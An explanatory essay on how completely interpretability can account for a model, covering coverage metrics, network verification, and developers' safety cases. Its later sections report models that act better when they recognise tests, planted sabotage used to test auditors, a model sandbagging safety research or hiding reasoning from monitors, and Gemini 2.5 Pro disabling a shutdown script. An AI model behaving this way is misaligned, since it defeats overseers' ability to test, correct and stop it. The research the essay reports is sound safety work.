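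Measurements of density and depth put upper bounds on how much of the model's computation an explanation of one behaviour must cover. If a trace with 30% of the connections reproduces the next token, an explanation of that token can leave out the other 70%, though someone must still work out what the 30% does. The bounds can't be combined. Half of a model's layers may be enough for a knowledge test and 30% of its connections enough for one token, but that doesn't mean 15% of the model would be enough for either.

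## Coverage measures from software and hardware verification

Engineers who build aircraft software and computer chips have long had to show that they examined every part of a system. They measure this by coverage, the share of the system that they have examined with tests or proofs. There are several standards for what counts as examining a part, and the strictest come close to what a complete account requires.

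### Code that nobody asked for

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is stricter because the tests must take every choice in the program both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires engineers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay fixed (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*).

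Suppose an aircraft should raise its landing gear if it is airborne (A) and either the pilot (B) or the autopilot (C) has given the command. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: airborne | B: pilot | C: autopilot | Gear should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Branch coverage needs only tests 1 and 2. If a programmer forgot the autopilot and wrote "A and B", the program would pass both but fail test 4. For a decision with 20 independent conditions, 21 tests can be enough for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

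Aviation authorities use the DO-178C standard to approve aircraft software. It requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic and allows weaker coverage for less critical software. NASA requires 100% MC/DC for its safety-critical software and lists similar standards for cars and nuclear plants.

Under DO-178C, engineers write a test for each requirement, rather than writing tests just to raise the coverage figure. They run all the tests and then look for code that never ran. Rapita Systems, which makes tools for this work, gives three possible reasons for such code. The code may do something essential that no requirement mentions, in which case the engineers add the requirement and a test for it. A requirement may lack a test. Or the code may serve no purpose, in which case they remove it. LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*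 adds deactivated code, such as an option meant for a different aircraft, which engineers have to identify and justify.

The result resembles a complete account, because every statement that runs has a stated reason to be there. But the method depends on two facts about software: programmers write statements for a reason, and engineers can delete any statement without one. A neuron that nobody can explain may still affect the output, so developers can't simply delete it.

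### Changing a design that has passed

Tests cover only the inputs tried. Chip designers also use model checking, in which a program examines every state a design can reach and proves that the design always obeys a written rule, the specification. The proof visits every reachable part of the design, so counting visits would always give 100%. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) instead ask whether each part plays any role in the proof.

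To find out which parts of a design a specification covers, verification engineers make a small change to the design, called a mutation, such as flipping one signal in one state, and run the proof again. If the proof now fails, the specification covers the part they changed, but if it still passes, the specification never depended on that part.

One example is a design that sends grants to two users. The specification requires that every grant to the first user is eventually followed by a grant to the second. On one path, the second user gets two grants. Cancelling the later grant breaks the rule, but cancelling the earlier one doesn't, because the later one still satisfies it. The earlier grant may be a mistake, or the designer may have forgotten to write a rule that requires it.

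A rule can also hold only because the situation it covers never arises. "Every request is eventually granted" is true of a design that never sends a request. Deleting some of a design's behaviour can't break a rule about all of its behaviour, so after a deletion Chockler and colleagues check whether the rule now holds only for this reason. In the earlier example, cancelling the grant to the first user leaves the rule true only because there is no longer a first grant for the second user's grant to follow.

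Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman, in *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, call mutation the most common basis for coverage in model checking. It is also the closest formal relative of a complete account. Ablation shows whether a part of a network affects behaviour. A mutation test shows whether somebody's description of the system depends on that part. Together they give a precise meaning to a gap in an account: a change that alters the network's behaviour but leaves every claim in the account true. The coverage of an account would then be

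coverage = (changes that alter behaviour and break a claim) / (changes that alter behaviour)

A copy of the weights would score 100% on this measure, so the account would also have to be short. Changing one part at a time would miss parts that back each other up. The result also depends on the scope of each change. Chockler and colleagues distinguish between flipping a signal on every visit to a state and flipping it on only one visit. Researchers can similarly remove an attention head at every token or at just one. Chockler and colleagues conclude that no single measure can be absolute.

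### Counting neurons instead of lines

Ordinary code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because the program performs the same multiplications on every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test.

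The program DeepXplore starts with an ordinary input and adjusts it to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same job disagree. If one driving network turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the correct answer. In tests on 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, DeepXplore found, on average, one error per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph but turned right, into the guardrail, on a darker version of it. DeepXplore's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

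Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes several, including k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's normal range of outputs into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. Four versions of MC/DC for networks treat neurons in one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. The simplest version requires two test inputs between which the decision neuron and only one of the condition neurons switch on or off.

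The errors DeepXplore found don't show that coverage helped, because the program was also searching for disagreement. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the deliberate search for inputs that fool the network. Such inputs turned up throughout the finely divided space that the more detailed measures use, while natural examples were very sparse there.

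Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), tested the assumption by extending two well-known methods of attacking networks so that the attacks also raised neuron coverage. In most of their set-ups, tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural, and produced a less even spread of outputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison, this time using a larger model and sharper images, and again found that searching for coverage was less effective than using gradients to search for errors.

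One reason is that activating a neuron doesn't test everything it does. Tigges and colleagues' neuron for Colorado, which occasionally responds to tornadoes, would count as covered after a single text about Denver. Billions of words of test text could give a language model nearly full neuron coverage and still leave many rare combinations of neurons untested.

### Full coverage and a missed fault

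A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem. With ReLU(*x*) short for max(0, *x*), the network computes

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Suppose the output controls a valve that must be fully shut (0) or fully open (1). The rule is that the output is never strictly between 0 and 1.

| Test | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
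| *x* = 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| *x* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Broken |

The first two tests pass, and together they switch each neuron both on and off. Neuron coverage is 100%, but the valve is half open at *x* = 0.5.

An MC/DC-style criterion would do better here. If each neuron has to switch while the other stays the same, the tests must include an *x* above 0 and no greater than 1. Every such test except *x* = 1 exposes the fault. But if the rule forbade only outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, tests at −1, 0.2 and 2 would satisfy the stricter criterion and pass, even though *x* = 0.5 would break the rule. The output changes continuously even while the same neurons stay on, so one passing test doesn't show that every input activating those neurons would pass.

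### A unit, a mutation and a specification

To calculate a coverage figure for an explanation, researchers would need a unit to count, a mutation to apply to each unit, and a specification that a mutation could break. The two-neuron network makes this concrete. Three true claims about it can serve as the specification:

| Change to the network | "Output never exceeds 1" | "Output is never below 0" | "Output is 1 whenever *x* is at least 1" |
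|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | True | True |
| Remove the first neuron | True | False | False |
| Remove the second neuron | False | True | False |
| Second neuron switches on at 0.5, not 1 | True | True | False |

If the unit is a neuron and the mutation is removal, the first claim covers only the second neuron, so coverage is 50%. Adding the second claim raises coverage to 100%, but both claims remain true after the change in the last row, which halves the output for large inputs. The third claim becomes false under any of the three changes. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the researchers also report which mutations they tried.

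Researchers haven't agreed on a unit for large networks, though candidates include heads, neurons, features and rank-one parts. Anyone with the weights can make mutations by changing them, but choosing the right mutations is harder. Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's score depends on what replaces the removed parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary found more damaging combinations the longer it searched.

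Neural networks mostly lack a specification. A chip designer can write down when each user should get a grant, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the right answer to every question people ask a language model. An explanation could serve as its own specification if its predictions were precise enough to be proved wrong. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket counting comes close, because it predicts when the model will close two brackets. "This neuron fires on legal terms" is too vague, because it would still be true if a mutation halved the strength of every firing.

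Even with a good specification, the test would take a lot of computation. Gemma 2 2B has about 240,000 neurons, so changing them one at a time and checking each altered model on 1,000 prompts would take about 240 million runs. Finding neurons that back each other up would require changing them in pairs, and there are about 29 billion pairs.

### What network verifiers can prove

Some properties of a network are simple enough to specify, and a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that they hold for every input in a chosen set. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Showing that none exists proves the property.

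The method that needs the least compute tracks the range of every neuron. In the valve network, if *x* is between −1 and 2, the first neuron is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts the output between −1 and 2. This range is too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 1, because the method treats the two neurons as independent although both depend on *x*.

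A complete verifier also splits the problem into cases. If both neurons are off, the output is 0. If only the first is on, the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If both are on, the output is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1, which completes the proof. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, but the problem is NP-complete, like the search for small circuits.

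Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on what verifiers had to prove at an annual contest. These were some of the tasks:

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Property to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Two safety conditions in every state within set bounds |
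| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice to turn |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after a tiny change to an image |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after a tiny change to an image |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to one or more pixels |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. The vision transformers and VGG16 were in a separate track, so these totals don't include them. The number of weights can be a poor guide to difficulty. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and verifying a network against changes to a single pixel is a much smaller problem than verifying it against changes to the whole image.

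Most of the properties are local. If a verifier proves that tiny changes to a photograph of a cat never change the label, the proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies. The controller certificates cover every state within their bounds, but those networks are very small. The organisers also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another.

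A mutation test like those used for chips is feasible for the smallest networks. The contest had 186 ACAS Xu problems, each involving a network with 300 neurons. Removing each neuron in turn and repeating the proof would take 55,800 runs, or at most about 75 days on one machine at the contest's limit of 116 seconds per run. The results would show which neurons the ten rules depend on, though some runs might time out without an answer.

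Verifying larger networks quickly runs into memory limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons. They split the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. They also completed a proof about a CIFAR-100 classifier. When a verifier had to split a problem into many cases, it used most of the memory for settings it kept for each neuron, which their method didn't divide.

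### Aircraft with learned parts

One purpose of coverage analysis in DO-178C, an aviation software standard, is to find unintended functions. If aircraft software includes a neural network, a single test can run all of the network's code, so full code coverage can't show that the network has no unintended functions.

Kaulen and colleagues include a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, and cite its 2023 report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on using formal methods to gain assurance about learned components. The benchmark's networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. Verifiers check three kinds of property:

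- Small errors in the sensor readings change the estimate only slightly.
- The estimate moves in the expected direction when certain readings rise or fall.
- Readings within given ranges lead to an estimate within a given range.

Collins describes this kind of checking as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. It is not enough by itself, because a network could satisfy all three kinds of property and still behave oddly on readings that none of them covers.

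### Proofs about attention heads

Transformers are harder to verify than most of the networks in the contest. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proved that finding the worst-case output of a single attention head is NP-hard when the query and the other tokens can all vary within ranges, even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, or each token can change only to one of a list of alternatives, a program can find the exact worst case efficiently. Ataei notes that existing verifiers don't limit how loose their bounds can be, so a weak result could come from either a fragile model or loose bounds. His method does limit this. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than a leading method, typically by a factor of four to 20.

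In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used proofs to test published claims about what attention heads do. The indirect-object circuit includes two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that detect repeated names. The researchers tested both heads on 60 sentences, allowing every entry of the token vectors to change by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one. With changes of up to 0.002, they couldn't prove it for either head in any sentence.

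Two heads with the same label can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they do the job. But the researchers estimate that the changes in this test, of 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn one token into its nearest neighbour, so these proofs don't cover replacing even one word.

The method also gives weaker results in deeper layers and larger models. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, it certified 41% of the cases tested, taking about 45 minutes per sample. A direct search for failures found none in 91% of the cases, and the gap comes mainly from loose bounds. For GPT-2 small's final output, the method certified that the top token would stay ahead of the next 19 candidates on 45 of 50 samples, but ahead of the whole vocabulary on only 20. Results that span several layers also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied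 by a safety factor, so they are weaker than full proofs.

Nobody can test every input to confirm that a model never reveals a password, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. A verifier that only runs the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. To avoid this, it needs a set of texts with a compact description, such as a fixed template, and must use that description in the proof. However, people who want to misuse the model can write texts outside that set.

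## What developers say and show about models in use

Verifiers can't yet handle models as large as the ones people use every day, so developers have to argue for the safety of those models in other ways. They publish system cards, which describe the tests run on a new model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A complete account of where a model does its cognition would strengthen that argument, but Anthropic doesn't have one.

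### Looking inside Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might be hiding harmful goals. The company conceded that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to settle the question by studying the model alone. It compared the problem to judging people, saying that neuroscience can't rule out that someone is lying either.

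Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated AI agents. Anthropic thought they would probably have caught a harmful goal that was active in many situations, though it wasn't certain. It didn't think they were likely to catch one that was active only in situations they hadn't studied. For example, if a model misbehaved only when it read an invoice from one particular company, the features behind that behaviour could stay inactive on every prompt the researchers tried. Anthropic gave no figure for how much of the model's computation they had examined.

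Interpretability was more useful for the narrower problem that models can recognise a test and behave better during it. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Researchers then found a direction in the activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic ran most of the important tests of Opus 4.6 both with and without changes of this kind. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes similar work on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026. Researchers looked for activations showing that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed them to see whether its behaviour changed.

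The Sonnet 4.5 result needed only one direction, which is far less than an account of the whole network. Subtracting that direction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%. It could also be lower if the subtraction itself disturbed the model. To find out, researchers would have to identify everything in the model that registers a test, which is a smaller version of the completeness problem.

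Anthropic's broadest claim about where Opus 4.6 does its cognition is that a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the model's written reasoning, because the reasoning possible in a single pass through its layers is much simpler. If a subject never appears in the text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Anthropic has little confidence, however, that the text is a full record of how the model reaches an answer.

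Two tests support this. In one, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved maths problems just as well, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. In the other, they told the model to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its reasoning for a monitor to read, and 16% of the time when it couldn't reason in writing.

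This argument puts a limit on what the unexplained part of the model could be doing, but it doesn't explain what that part does. That may be enough for safety while the limit is low, but the limit rises as models improve at reasoning without text. Filler tokens already help Opus 4.6 a little, and the paraphrase test covered only maths.

### Planting faults to test the auditors

Anthropic has tested its audits much as chip designers test a specification, by introducing faults on purpose. It gave models harmful or odd traits and checked whether investigators found them:

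| Model | Planted trait | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Subtle misalignment, trained to be hard to find | People | Found it and traced its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Ten quirks, added by written instructions | An automated audit | Found seven |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four versions | Subtle misalignment from realistic training | An automated audit, then a brief manual review | Found problems in all four |
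| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three saboteurs and two harmless models | Open sabotage | A person with an AI agent | Found all three, with no false alarms |

These results are the closest thing in the February report to a coverage figure, but they measure the share of planted faults that the investigators found. An investigator can find a fault without understanding much of the model, and many of the methods only involve giving the model tasks and reading its answers. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams found a planted fault, and only some made good use of interpretability tools.

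The result of seven out of ten also comes from a small sample. Even if the ten quirks were a random selection of everything that could go wrong, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. One of the three misses was a model that quietly did poor work on research, which is among the risks Anthropic worries about most. All the altered models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and only in the Haiku exercise did the researchers put much effort into hiding the trait.

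A capable model might also misbehave too rarely to show up in tests. If it misbehaved in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations would have about a 1% chance of including a case, while 100 million conversations with the public would include about 100. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could plan failures this rare, but the test didn't bring out the model's full ability, and the company had no confidence in the result.

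### An argument from what models can't do

Much of the February case rests on the model's limitations. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it could have used and accidentally deleted files. Anthropic took these mistakes as indirect evidence that the model couldn't have kept a harmful goal hidden through many monitored tests.

The company then assessed eight ways a model could help bring about a catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in code or copying its own weights to an outside computer. It rated the protection from the model's apparent lack of harmful intentions as strong for three of them and moderate for five. It rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate for five and weak for three. Anthropic added that its understanding of the limits of the model's capabilities plays "a central role" in many of the arguments, even where it doesn't appear in the ratings.

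Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models, including Claude Mythos 5, and makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The eight do not include a claim that researchers understand the models' internals. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

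METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

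A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also relied partly on what Claude Opus 4 couldn't do when it agreed that the model posed little risk.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm gets weaker as models become more capable. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but also as better at working around restrictions. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A good enough account of a model's internals could replace the argument from limited ability, since it would still hold if the model were capable of doing harm.

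### Amodei's target for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He envisioned something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, flaws in its safeguards, and its overall strengths and weaknesses. He said he would bet strongly on such a scan working within five to ten years, even for very advanced models.

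Detecting most problems with a scan is a much easier goal than giving a complete account, because the scan doesn't have to explain everything else. The February 2026 report still fell well short of that goal. Anthropic wrote that its interpretability research couldn't yet give a comprehensive description of a model's goals and reasoning. With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic still relies on the argument from limited ability for much of the assurance that Amodei hoped a scan would provide.

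Amodei also argued against mandating such scans at that stage, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Some laws already require explanations of individual decisions, though not an account of everything else a model computes. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders must be able to explain their decisions and therefore can't use models that nobody can see inside.

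### Why one team gave up on full understanding

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering in 2025, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team had judged its progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with a given number of features. The error shrank, but nobody could say how much that mattered, or how small the error had to be before the features were good enough to rely on.

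The team learned more when it tested the features on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would cope better with unfamiliar text, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. They were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, collecting examples of it and using a simpler method usually worked better. In the Sonnet 4.5 test, for example, sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler ways of finding the direction to subtract.

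The team now recommends choosing a task that would show real progress on a safety problem and starting with the methods that take the least effort. It followed this advice when Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, seemed to resist being shut down. The model was solving a list of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

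Nobody had to examine the model's neurons, which is a strong argument for simple methods, at least when the odd behaviour is visible and the model's reasoning describes it honestly. The approach would be less convincing with a model that was trying to hide something, because its reasoning could falsely present the behaviour as confusion.

Some critics of the change replied that great discoveries seldom come from research with a planned payoff. The team accepts this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended science. But it thinks researchers already favour such work more than its results justify, because they enjoy it.

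### The case for continuing

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the ambitious goal with an analogy from programming. Someone looking for a bug can make a program print a few values as it runs, but each run reveals only a little, and this partial picture can mislead. A debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way with questions such as whether a model is scheming, where different hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour.

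Gao is also thinking of future models that may look very different from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better idea of which changes would break it. He says that many practical methods are certain to break at some point, and that researchers are only hoping they last long enough.

Nanda's team wants goals that give clear feedback, and Gao thinks full understanding can be one. One test replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and measures how much worse the model performs. Researchers could make such tests stricter until they had an interpretable version of OpenAI's GPT-1, then use what they learned to build an interpretable GPT-2. These tests wouldn't fully answer the complaint about sparse autoencoders, because researchers would still have to decide how small the loss in performance must be before they can safely rely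 on an explanation.

Training a model until a warning sign disappears may only hide the problem. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that researchers who understood the cause could fix it instead. The commenter judges existing research programmes by whether they could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI.

The commenter who called complete human understanding unattainable thinks even approximate arguments are hard to make in practice, because of complications like self-repair. This commenter also sees little reason to distinguish ambitious researchers from pragmatic ones if the ambitious ones settle for approximate arguments. A third commenter, a mathematician, asks whether every small region of the data might have its own correct explanation even if no single explanation holds everywhere. Together, these local explanations might account for all of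 the computation, but someone would have to check that the regions covered every input that mattered.

The two camps agree about most of the facts. Nanda's team doesn't rule out that the ambitious approach could work with enough time, and Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. They disagree more about how far safety can rest on partial understanding. The Sonnet 4.5 result shows that researchers can use partial understanding to repair a test when they already know what is wrong with it. Gao worries about faults that nobody has identified, or that have several possible explanations.

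### Training a model to do the explaining

Jacob Steinhardt thinks both sides are partly right. In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), he agrees with Nanda's team that research needs measurable tasks, and with Gao that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, which an efficient explanation has to reflect. His proposal is to train an AI assistant to understand another model:

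1. Choose a task that requires knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding neurons whose removal switches off a behaviour.
2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Build or train the assistant so that people can get at what it has learned.

His group's first version is called a Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder has to predict the model's behaviour from this list alone. The group first trains the system on activations and outputs from ordinary web text, then trains it to answer people's questions. Because the decoder can use only the list, a person can inspect the concepts behind each answer.

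The method can use more data and computing power without more human effort, which is an advantage over tracing circuits by hand. Steinhardt expects that, with enough of both, the assistant would come to understand the model completely. But a transcoder can match a model's outputs while computing them differently, and an assistant that predicts behaviour perfectly could do the same. The assistant could also miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one training text in ten million, ignoring it barely reduces the assistant's accuracy. A commenter who likes the proposal suggests testing these assistants on prompts unlike any in their training.

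The understanding would also be in the assistant's weights, which nobody has explained. People could question the assistant, but they would have a complete account only if it could write down its understanding in a form that they or another program could check.

### Whether automated researchers change the cost

How incomplete an understanding people should accept depends on how much time they have. In 2025, Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years before he expected a reliable way to scan a model. He hoped that export controls on computer chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two and that they could use part of it for interpretability research. The other hope is that AI will do most of that research.

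A rough calculation shows why using AI agents is attractive. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and Gao and his colleagues spent about a day explaining each simple circuit in sparse models. At that rate, a million circuits would take about 4,000 person-years, while a thousand AI agents working at the same pace would take 1,000 days.

The evidence is that AI speeds up research considerably but doesn't yet replace researchers. In Anthropic's February survey, none of the 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They said it had trouble managing week-long tasks, revising its views in light of new information and finding simple solutions.

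Benzinga (2026) reported that by August Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because its tests had become too easy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models in use by mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

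Large gains on some tasks can produce a much smaller gain overall. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes half of the work two and a half times as fast. That half now takes 20 days and the rest still takes 50, so the project finishes only about 1.4 times as fast. In interpretability, agents can already label neurons, trace connections and run audits. It is less clear that they can identify the right units or determine what would count as a finished explanation. If the best methods still score zero on the strictest measures, running them more times won't produce a complete account.

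Automation also raises a problem of trust. The first of the eight dangers in Anthropic's February report is that a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, for example by writing faulty code or drawing false conclusions. Each act could be as simple as doing a task badly when an easy chance arose. Anthropic rated monitoring as only weak protection against this and relied mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 was not inclined to do it. Developers who used a model to explain itself or a closely related model would be assuming part of what they wanted to establish.

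Anthropic considered whether Claude models that grade other Claude models might cover up for them, and thought it unlikely, partly because researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts. Checking explanations of millions of circuits by hand would be much harder. A better safeguard is to ask for explanations that a simple program can check, as with the proofs about small networks. The program would reject a false step no matter who wrote it, whereas a model grading another model's description might accept one.
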